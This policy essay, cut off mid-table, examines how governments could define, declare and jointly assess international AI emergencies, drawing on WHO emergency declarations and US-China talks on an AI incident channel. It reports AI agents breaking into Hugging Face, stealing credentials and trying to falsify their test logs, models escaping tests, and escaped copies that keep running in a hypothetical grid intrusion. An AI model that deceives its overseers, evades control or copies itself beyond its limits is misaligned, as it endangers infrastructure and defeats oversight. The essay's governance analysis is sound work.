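Some harms don't begin at a moment that anyone could report. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild cases in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

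Harms like these occur in many countries every week, so they would always lead to escalation at gate 6. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that governments agree on a tolerance and raise the alarm only when a harm exceeds it. Banks, for example, see some fraud every day and raise the alarm only when their losses exceed a set limit. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

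Once developers had agreed on what to count, they would have to measure it continuously instead of publishing an occasional study. Nobody could set a sensible tolerance until they had done so. For now, each company in effect decides for itself what rate is normal.

Statistics alone cannot set the tolerance. If a developer checks a random sample of a million users and normally finds 700 at risk, chance alone will move the count by about 26 in a typical week, and a count above 780 would be a good reason to investigate. But if it checks 700 million users and normally finds 490,000 at risk, a rise of less than half a percent would be too large to attribute to chance, though few people would think it justified an international meeting. Someone has to decide how large a rise matters, and countries may well disagree.

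The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the alarm sounds when a harm is 20% more common than in the previous year. A harm that grows by 15% a year will never set it off, even though it will double in five years. To catch a slow rise, governments would need a second alarm that compares each year with a fixed starting point.

Criteria that different assessors apply alike matter when a loss of control is gradual. Two governments might measure the share of decisions in their power grids that AI systems make without human review, and agree to meet if it rises ten percentage points above its 2026 level. They could do this even if they disagreed completely about whether such systems are dangerous.

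### One attack under two sets of criteria

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole credentials, but no deaths or injuries are known. Whether this was a reportable incident depends on the rules.

| Question | SB 53 | Framework by Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone hurt? | No, so most of the triggers do not apply | Not required for an immediate trigger |
| Had OpenAI lost control? | Counts only if someone died or was injured | Escalate unless OpenAI's ability to stop the agents is confirmed |
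| Did the agents deceive OpenAI? | Counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | No separate question |
| Could it happen elsewhere? | Not a criterion | Alert if severe harm was narrowly avoided |
| Verdict | No report required | Escalate or alert |

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The clause on deception comes closest, since the agents had tried to falsify their test logs. But they were trying to pass the test, and a lawyer could easily deny that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

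The other framework gives a stronger response, but the response depends on who assesses the event and when. On 16 July nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were, so nobody could confirm that their developer could stop them, which points to escalation. After 21 July, an assessor who accepted that OpenAI could switch its agents off would find that the loss-of-control trigger was not met and probably end with an alert, since Anthropic's models had broken out of tests too. An assessor who learned that OpenAI found another copy running on 29 July might go back to escalation.

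OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information. If such conduct triggered a reporting duty, the rule would have covered the July attack without requiring that anyone be hurt, and two assessors could apply it more consistently than "loss of control". But it fits that attack rather closely, and would miss agents that rented servers with their developer's money and copied themselves there, because they would not have bypassed anyone else's security.

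## Deciding who declares an emergency and when to revise it

Even if Country A and Country B agreed on the wording of an alarm, someone would still have to sound it. In public health, the WHO's Director-General does this by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Directors-General have done so nine times since 2009, and critics have accused them of declaring too soon and, more often, too late.

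### How a declaration works

To be a PHEIC under the IHR, an event must be extraordinary, endanger people in other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. At an earlier stage, national officials use a separate test in Annex 2 to decide whether to report an event.

The Director-General assesses what is known and consults the government of the affected state. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still declare an emergency, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*. Few international officials can announce, over a government's objections, that an event on its territory endangers other countries. Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, quotes the legal scholar David Fidler on the "radical nature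 of the PHEIC power".

The Director-General also asks an Emergency Committee for advice, but makes the final decision. The WHO assembles a new committee for each event from a roster of experts, one of whom the affected state should nominate. Using mpox as an example, WHO (2023) explains that members receive documents through a shared website and meet over Zoom.

When the WHO declares an emergency, it also issues temporary recommendations on what governments should do about the disease and what they should avoid, such as closing borders. These are not legally binding. The WHO has to review them every three months, and the committee usually meets again to advise whether the emergency should continue.

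For years, the International Health Regulations (IHR) allowed only a yes-or-no decision on whether an event was an emergency. Amendments that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely across countries, or probably will, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

### Too soon and too late

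The WHO declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009, over a new influenza virus, H1N1, that had reached three countries. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The pandemic turned out milder than many people had feared, and critics accused the WHO of overreacting and frightening the public. A WHO-sponsored study later estimated that H1N1 was about as deadly as seasonal influenza, but that it took more years of life because a larger share of the dead were under 65.

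Nobody knew in April 2009 how deadly the virus was, so the charge that the WHO overreacted relies heavily on hindsight. The critics' complaint about secrecy was stronger, because outsiders could not check committee members for conflicts of interest during the emergency. The WHO did not publish the members' names until 2011.

The WHO made the opposite mistake with Ebola in West Africa. It published its notice of the outbreak on 23 March 2014, but the committee did not meet until 6 August, 136 days later. Nearly 1,000 people had died by the time the Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, and more than 11,000 eventually died. The Christian Science Monitor's *Congo ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency* (2019) reports that, according to internal documents, the WHO delayed partly because it feared angering the affected countries.

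*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak already met the legal criteria in March. It says the WHO hesitated because it had become more passive, and suggests that the overreaction to H1N1 had sped up that change. If so, one harm of a false alarm is that the next real one comes late. This explanation is plausible, but the fear of offending governments could explain the delay equally well. According to *Epidemic Failure*, a WHO panel conceded in 2015 that early warnings had not led to an effective response.

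### Refusing for reasons outside the rules

The next big Ebola outbreak began in August 2018 in North Kivu, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The committee advised against a declaration three times. In October there were 216 confirmed cases and 139 deaths, and the committee thought a declaration was not warranted at that time. In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in one, though added benefit is not among the three criteria.

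By the committee's third meeting, in June, a family had carried the virus into Uganda. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reports that the committee considered the Ugandan cases "not unexpected". *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) points out that the committee called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread internationally and asked other countries for more money. The committee still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

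On 14 July doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a Congolese city of almost two million people on the border with Rwanda. Three days later the committee recommended declaring an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did so. More than 1,600 people had died by then. According to allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), the committee cited the Goma case among its reasons. This is odd, because Goma is in Congo, and the deaths in Uganda a month earlier were much better evidence of international spread.

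The committee judged whether the event was an emergency by asking whether declaring one would help, which is a different question. It reasonably feared that a declaration would lead other countries to close their borders, which would hurt Congo's economy and keep aid workers out. Country A would probably make the same argument about its laboratory, and might say that an announcement would panic the markets or tip off whoever was behind the intrusion. If one body has to answer both questions, it should at least publish the answers separately.

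### Waiting for the affected state's data

The committee on COVID-19 had 15 members and first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. On the first day it did not have enough data from China to reach a view. On the second day its members were almost evenly split, and the committee said it was too early to declare a PHEIC. Villarreal (2022) notes that the members asked the Chinese authorities for more data. They met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared a PHEIC that day, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries.

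Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) raises the concern that the WHO and its advisers misinterpreted the criteria. The wording of the IHR supports this concern. An event only has to "potentially" require a coordinated response, so missing data is a poor reason to wait. The purpose of a declaration is another reason not to wait. Jee, who sat on the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that the declaration was partly meant to alert countries with weak public health systems so that they could prepare.

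It is hard to say whether the lost week mattered. Many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so an earlier declaration might not have made them act sooner. The more important problem for AI is that the committee's timing depended on data from the state with the most to lose from a declaration.

### Going ahead without the committee

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox. In June 2022, as it was spreading, the committee decided that the outbreak was not yet a PHEIC. The committee split again in July, with six members in favour of a declaration and nine against. Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway on 23 July, when 75 countries had reported more than 17,000 cases.

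The Director-General broke no rule, since the committee only advises him. But a government that had counted on the committee to restrain him would have learned that the committee could not. The outbreak later shrank, and the WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. The declaration may have helped to shrink the outbreak, so the decline does not show who was right.

On 17 May 2026 Tedros went further and declared a PHEIC before any committee had met. Ebola had broken out again in Congo, this time in Ituri, the province north of North Kivu. In remarks on 20 May, he confirmed that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and he cited Article 12 of the IHR. Under that article, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, the Director-General assesses the event, consults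 the affected states and then seeks the committee's views.

Tedros had some striking evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in Ituri from just 13 samples, which suggested that many more people were infected. Two travellers with no apparent link had tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours of each other. No approved vaccine existed for this species of the virus. He decided at the same time that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

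The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points. Congo had 51 confirmed cases by 20 May and more than 200 by the end of the month. Declaring early therefore looks justified, although it gained only two days.

It also allowed an error. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a second test came back negative, and the WHO corrected the statement the same day. A committee might have caught the error. The declaration did not depend on the Kinshasa case, but a body that decides on two days' evidence will sometimes rely on a claim that turns out to be false.

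### What the record shows about timing and consistency

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, studied the delay between the start of an outbreak and collective action in three emergencies: H1N1, the West African Ebola outbreak and Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that the WHO suspected in 2016 of causing birth defects. They considered seven hypotheses about what lengthens or shortens this delay. Slow mobilisation after the world knew about an outbreak caused more of the delay than poor surveillance beforehand. York University, where Hoffman works, blames "political dilly-dallying".

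Hoffman and Silverberg had expected faster responses to outbreaks that were more severe or threatened more people, but the three cases did not support this. Responses seemed to be faster when the disease was new, when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays and when it infected American citizens. Three cases are too few to test seven hypotheses, and Hoffman and Silverberg offer these as ideas for others to test. Still, an AI emergency that began in a poor country over the New Year might get a slower response.

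To check consistency, Mullen and colleagues collected the official statements from all 66 committee meetings up to early 2020, which covered nine outbreaks. For each statement, they noted which of the three criteria the committee relied on and how it explained them. They found that committees had interpreted every criterion in more than one way. One of the outbreaks was MERS, a respiratory disease first found in Saudi Arabia, which never became a PHEIC in ten meetings.

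| Criterion | One reading | A different reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Poor knowledge of the virus counted (H1N1, Zika) | No committee called the event extraordinary, though the virus was new (MERS, COVID-19) |
| International spread | The coming pilgrimage to Mecca added to the risk (polio) | The committee did not count the pilgrimage as a factor (MERS) |
| Coordinated response | It was enough that the event needed one (H1N1, polio, Ebola in West Africa) | A good response already under way was a reason not to declare (an earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018) |

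In its first statement, the Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency but did not explicitly mention any of the criteria. The 2016 yellow fever committee advised against declaring one, although it said that the outbreaks threatened other states and that the response needed more international support.

Mullen and colleagues left out the press conferences that followed most meetings. Committees may also have reasoned more carefully in private than their statements suggest, but that would not help a government that has only the statement. Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees address each criterion separately in their statements and give the evidence for it. They also recommend including experts in global health law, which no committee had done. Tedros's declaration of May 2026 did address each criterion separately, so readers could easily check it and see that the Kinshasa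 error made no difference.

### Whether a declaration produces agreement

A WHO emergency declaration reaches every government at once, so each knows that the others have heard it too. Governments may still not do what the WHO advises.

In 2014 Canada and Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the countries worst affected by Ebola, against the WHO's advice. When the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, it recommended against any restrictions on travel or trade. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (Lee, Grépin and colleagues, 2023) discusses this advice. The day after the declaration, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. According to Opinio Juris, states had not complied with the WHO's recommendations in earlier emergencies either.

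The United States declared an emergency of its own on the same day, so it accepted the WHO's reading of the danger but rejected its advice. The two governments in the invented case would differ in the same way if they agreed on p but had different action thresholds. Ignoring such advice may not always be a mistake. The WHO said in 2026 that closing borders against Ebola has "no basis in science", because it pushes travellers towards unmonitored crossings. But New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and had very few deaths from COVID-19 that year.

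Travel bans also make the next outbreak harder to detect. Alexandra Phelan, a global health expert, told The Christian Science Monitor that if governments see a declaration as a punishment, they may stop reporting outbreaks. Robert Steffen, who chaired the Kivu committee, could only warn states not to use the declaration as "an excuse" for restrictions.

In a better example, the WHO advised Congo and Uganda in May 2026 to consider postponing mass gatherings, and within days Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. The WHO also thanked both governments for their "frankness". But Uganda had its own reasons to fear an outbreak in such a crowd, and both countries needed outside help.

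A powerful state can also leave the organisation. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the WHO, after President Donald Trump accused it of deferring to China over COVID-19. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 6 July 2021 (Jansen 2021). A new president cancelled the withdrawal before then, but the United States gave notice again in January 2025. In May 2026 allAfrica reported that health ministers meeting in Geneva were expected to discuss the implications of the American notice. The WHO had cut its staff after steep reductions in funding, and its members owed it nearly $360 million in contributions at the end of 2025.

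The American complaint in 2020 was more about whether the WHO could be trusted to judge the danger than about whether the virus was dangerous. A declaration can settle a factual question among governments that trust whoever makes it, but it will do much less to settle one between rivals if one of them thinks the other controls the judge.

### A single decider for AI

In most of the health cases, the affected states were poor and had little power over the WHO. An AI emergency would probably be more like January 2020, when the affected state was China. If the United States or China were Country A, it would own the laboratory, hold the logs and employ many of the people able to interpret them. It would also bear much of the cost of a shutdown, and the new body would probably depend on its money.

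A single decider would be fast. Suppose, as before, that the number of escaped copies doubles every two days. A decider who acted two days sooner than a committee, as Tedros did in May, would leave governments with half as many copies to find. A duty to consult the affected state could easily cancel that gain, since the copies would double again during a 48-hour consultation while Country A sent its lawyers. For AI, it would be better to consult Country A while warning everyone else.

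But even a fast decider needs evidence. Congo and Uganda shared their test results, so Tedros could act on eight cases. If Country A withheld the logs, the decider would have only Country B's network records and Country B's word. Declaring an emergency on that basis would take courage, and Country A might respond by leaving. In 2014, the WHO reportedly held back for fear of angering the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. That fear would surely be stronger if the government were in Washington or Beijing.

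### A committee that votes

A committee is more likely than a single member to judge an event correctly if its members' errors are independent. If each of 15 members has a 70% chance of being right, for example, a majority will be right about 95% of the time. As with the two AI monitors, most of this advantage disappears if the members make the same mistakes. In January 2020, all 15 members of the WHO's committee lacked the same Chinese data, and adding another 15 would not have helped.

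A vote also throws away information. Suppose nine members think there is a 30% chance that the agents are dangerous, six think there is a 60% chance, and each votes for an emergency only if danger seems more likely than not. The emergency fails by nine votes to six, the same split as over mpox. Yet the average estimate is

(9 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.60) / 15 = 0.42

That is above the action thresholds of both Country B (0.10) and Country A (0.40), but under the vote both would hear that there was no emergency. The members should report probabilities and let each government compare them with its own threshold.

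Rivals would also fight over the seats. The WHO includes an expert nominated by the affected state, which is harmless because its committee only advises. If a committee had the power to decide, the United States and China would each want several members and probably a veto. With vetoes, each could block declarations about its own laboratories, and most of the leading laboratories are in these two countries.

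### Alerts with several levels

Mullen and colleagues report that Tedros wanted intermediate levels, and they suggest that the all-or-nothing choice had hindered the committees. The amendments instead added a level above the PHEIC. A higher level would not have helped the Kivu committee, or the COVID-19 committee on 23 January, because each would have needed a milder option than a PHEIC to recommend.

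The WHO already uses grades for other purposes. It classed the Kivu outbreak internally as a level 3 emergency, its most serious grade, for almost the whole year in which the committee advised against declaring a PHEIC. In May 2026 the WHO rated the risk from the Ituri outbreak by place. allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026) lists it as "very high" for Congo and "high" for Uganda, while the WHO had rated the global risk as low two days earlier. The recommendations also varied by how exposed each group of countries was.

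Having several alert levels would suit governments with different thresholds. If the shared estimate of danger in the invented case is 0.25, the two countries would disagree about a single alarm that required a shutdown. Under a lower alert, every government might only have to preserve its records and look for copies of the agents. Both countries could accept this because the burden is small.

But each extra level creates another boundary to argue about. On the scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the invented case could belong at level 2 or level 4. A timid committee could also assign a middle level to an event it ought to call an emergency. If the WHO had had a middle level in the spring of 2014, it might have issued a moderate alert about Ebola and felt that it had done its part.

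States could also let more than one body declare an emergency. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, can declare a continental emergency, which *From PHEIC to PHECs* calls a pivotal development for the continent. It did so for mpox in August 2024, one day before the WHO declared an international one. States without a leading AI developer might want a similar body whose declarations neither the United States nor China could block. However, those two governments would give its judgement less weight, and if two bodies contradicted each other, everyone else would have to choose between them.

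For AI, it is probably best to let a single official issue the lowest alert immediately, but to require a committee to report before any higher alert is issued. A mistaken low alert would cause Country A some embarrassment and a few days of record-keeping, so it is reasonable to trust one person with that decision. Country A would be harmed far more by a mistaken call to close its leading laboratory, and it would never accept such a call from one person it had not chosen.

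### Changing the diagnosis later

On 1 February 2016 the WHO declared an emergency without knowing its cause. Babies in the Americas were being born with unusually small heads, and adults were developing a nerve disorder. Doctors suspected the Zika virus but had not proved the link. The declaration covered these clusters of cases and their possible link to Zika. By April the WHO was reporting a scientific consensus that Zika caused the birth defects, and in November it ended the emergency.

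A body could handle an ambiguous AI event the same way. It could declare that agents of unknown origin were spreading through power companies, call for help finding out why, and revise the explanation as evidence came in. Governments would not need to agree on the cause before the alert, and the alert might help them agree.

A review every three months would be too slow if escaped copies of an AI doubled every two days, because they could double 45 times before it. The first review should come within a day or two. A gradual loss of control raises the opposite problem, because little will have changed since the last meeting. The PHEIC for polio began in May 2014 and was still in force in 2026. The committee kept renewing it partly because it feared that complacency would threaten eradication. That may be wise, but governments can no longer take an emergency that has lasted 12 years as a sign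 that anything unusual is happening.

Reviews can also assess places differently. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee reviewing the Ituri outbreak praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, but considered the epidemic's rapid growth in Congo to be of "grave concern". The WHO can withdraw its advice gradually, too. When it ended the second mpox emergency in September 2025, it kept longer-term recommendations in place until August 2026.

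Ending an AI emergency would be harder than ending these, because a dormant copy of an agent gives no sign that it is there, while a continuing outbreak produces new patients. Country A would want the emergency lifted as soon as its laboratory had switched the agents off, but Country B might never feel safe. The declaration should therefore state what would end it. In the invented case, this could be an agreed period without unexplained connections after Country B has cleaned its controllers. The two governments could agree on that period more easily in the first week than after months of arguing about whether the danger had passed.

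Smaller corrections should be just as visible. When the WHO removed the Kinshasa case, it printed the old sentence and the new one under its statement, with the date, so anyone who had acted on the first version could see what had changed.

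## Setting up and rehearsing a joint assessment of AI events

No official can declare an international AI emergency the way the WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency. The closest thing to a shared procedure is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. By late November, neither government had publicly defined an incident or said who would staff the channel.

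### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China announced a dialogue on AI after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the visit in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he presented this as a communication channel, nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that subject.

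Within a week, China had accepted a channel during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to continue in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two agreements but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The disagreement is harmless, but the two governments evidently left the same meeting with different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology.

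They also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also reports Bessent's view that later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control.

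Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed the plan for a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents.

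Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account does not mention the incident channel. According to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions.

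The most specific result concerned military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told the television network CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, so a Chinese officer would have no text to consult, only Bessent's account of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

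### Which incidents would count

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the channel to a near miss at sea. It cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

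Neither government has linked this episode to the channel. CNN published its report two days before the talks in Manhattan, but that timing is weak evidence of a connection. The episode is still a useful test of how to define "incident", because it was a dangerous AI error in which no agent broke into anything.

Analysts have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. These two tests and Bessent's proposal would classify some events differently.

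| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm | National security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in Country B's grid, with the power still on | Yes | Not yet | Yes to Country B, probably not to Country A |
| An AI accident that shuts a hospital | Yes, if an agent broke in | Yes | Arguable |
| The chatbot's false report about the ship | No | No, because nobody boarded | Probably, but the Americans would have to report their own mistake |

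A harm test would often trigger too late, while Triolo's test would trigger early but perhaps too often. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July alone. If a tenth of those involved both countries, the line would carry about one warning a day, and the officers at each end might stop taking them seriously. Bessent's test leaves the judgement to whoever is alarmed or embarrassed. The Huxiu commentary says the main unsettled point is who decides that a threat to national security is serious.

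It may be best to let either government use the channel for any event, and to define only the events that it *must* report. Unauthorised access to the other country's critical infrastructure would be a sensible first entry on that list. The governments could then begin discussing an event without first agreeing on whether it is dangerous.

### Who would answer, and what they would share

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked "who sits at each end". Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has led for the Americans, but by late September China had not said who would staff its end of the line, according to Huxiu. A finance ministry is an odd choice to receive warnings about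 escaped agents unless it passes them to engineers within minutes.

Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. He adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington might not hear of an event at an American laboratory and so could not pass on a warning. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two governments protect the sensitive information shared through it.

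Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an event that involves nuclear command systems. This is sensible, though the officer who takes the call will seldom know whether the event was an accident or an attack. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They will need to settle which line to use when an AI agent of unknown origin is found in a military network. The safest rule is to send the same text on both lines.

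Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each side explained how it sees the risks. That conversation would be worth having, but the officers would still have no procedure to follow during an incident.

### What existing bodies could add

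Two international bodies could supply experts. The first is a network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The institutes' staff test models and have run joint tests of AI agents, so they could replay an incident or judge whether a log looks plausible. But China does not belong to the network, and no member can make a foreign laboratory open its records. The institutes also depend on companies' consent for much of their access to models.

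The second is the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to report every year on what is known about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It has members from both China and the United States, which makes it easier for Beijing to accept than the network. Washington is less likely to accept it, since the United States voted against appointing its members. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the panel has no power to demand a company's records. It is also set up to report once a year, which is too slow for deciding overnight whether a power grid is safe.

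The panel and the institutes could still do useful work before an incident. The panel could publish how often agents leave their test environments and how often this turns out to be harmless. The institutes could agree on how to copy, store and replay an agent's records, so that two governments would not have to argue about method during a crisis.

Better methods would not solve the problem of access. In December 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, some of them from national institutes and AI companies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on it. After an incident, investigators often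 cannot determine which system was involved, how someone had modified it, or where else it is running. The participants did not formally agree on these points, and a discussion is weaker evidence than a test. Still, Country B would need to know those three facts about the system, and neither international body could provide them.

### What exercises have shown

Few people have rehearsed any of this. In RAND's games about the attack on Los Angeles, every player played on the American side. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group in California, ran a somewhat more relevant simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington.

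The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants read the institute's research on AI risks, then played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. The scenario opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. It later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people. The teams had to judge uncertain reports and decide on a response in real time.

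Participants struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and contain the system. One of them, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case. The organisers concluded that current crisis response methods may not be suited to events this fast and ambiguous.

That is plausible, but the published account doesn't report the number of participants, what the teams decided, or any measure of whether they came closer together. The scenario also added so many complications that it would be hard to tell which caused the trouble. Having someone play China improves on RAND's design, though a participant at a Washington symposium may behave quite differently from an official in Beijing.

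*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for IST, makes the case for practising talks before a crisis. In a simple exercise, two teams could rehearse one event and write down, at each step, their probability that the event is dangerous. The organisers would then see which steps changed the teams' estimates.

### A three-day drill

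The following drill and its numbers are invented. It uses the agents in Country B's power grid. Both teams try to determine whether any copy of the agents is still running outside the laboratory's control.

| Hour | Step | Country A's estimate | Country B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Country B sends a warning | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Country A acknowledges it | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Both have preserved their evidence | 0.05 | 0.40 |
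| 12 | They exchange written estimates | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 20 | They have compared reasons | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 24 | Joint statement and precautions | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 72 | Review, after a search finds nothing | 0.04 | 0.10 |

*Hour 0.* Country B's duty officer sends half a page listing the addresses of the servers behind the intrusion and the times of the connections. The officer adds that Country B, acting alone, is about to put its substations under manual control, and accuses no one. Before reading the message, Country A, which has heard nothing from its laboratory, would have put the probability of danger at 0.01.

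At hour 1, an engineer in Country A replies by repeating the addresses and naming the company that rents the servers. A reply of only "received" could have come from a clerk, and Norway's rocket notice showed that such a receipt doesn't mean the message has reached the people who need it. Country A now takes the possibility seriously and puts it at 0.05. Country B stays at 0.40 because it has learned that someone is listening but nothing new about the agents.

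*Hours 1 to 6.* Each side preserves its evidence. Country A orders the laboratory and its cloud company to stop deleting old logs and to save the memory of any running agent before switching it off. The laboratory sends Country B a hash of its records so that Country B can detect any later changes to them. Country B copies the software on its controllers before cleaning them. This has to happen early because the natural first response, switching everything off and reinstalling it, destroys much of what investigators need. The estimates do not change, because nobody has read the evidence yet.

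At hour 12, each team writes down its probability that the event is dangerous and one page of reasons, without seeing the other's. The teams exchange hashes of their documents before the documents themselves, so neither can change its answer after seeing the other's. Each document contains a long random code so that nobody can guess the probability from the hash. To avoid a costly shutdown, Country A might still report a lower probability than it believes. The hashes cannot prevent that, but Country B can check the written reasons.

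Country A reports 0.08. The laboratory says it was running a test, but cannot explain one of the connections. Country B reports 0.45, because it has seen the agents send files to a server that is not on the laboratory's list.

*Hours 12 to 20.* The teams compare the reasons for their estimates. It helps to estimate separately how likely it is that the agents left the laboratory's control and, if they did, how likely it is that a copy is still running. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the overall estimate.

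| | Country A, hour 12 | Country A, hour 20 | Country B, hour 12 | Country B, hour 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents left the laboratory's control | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
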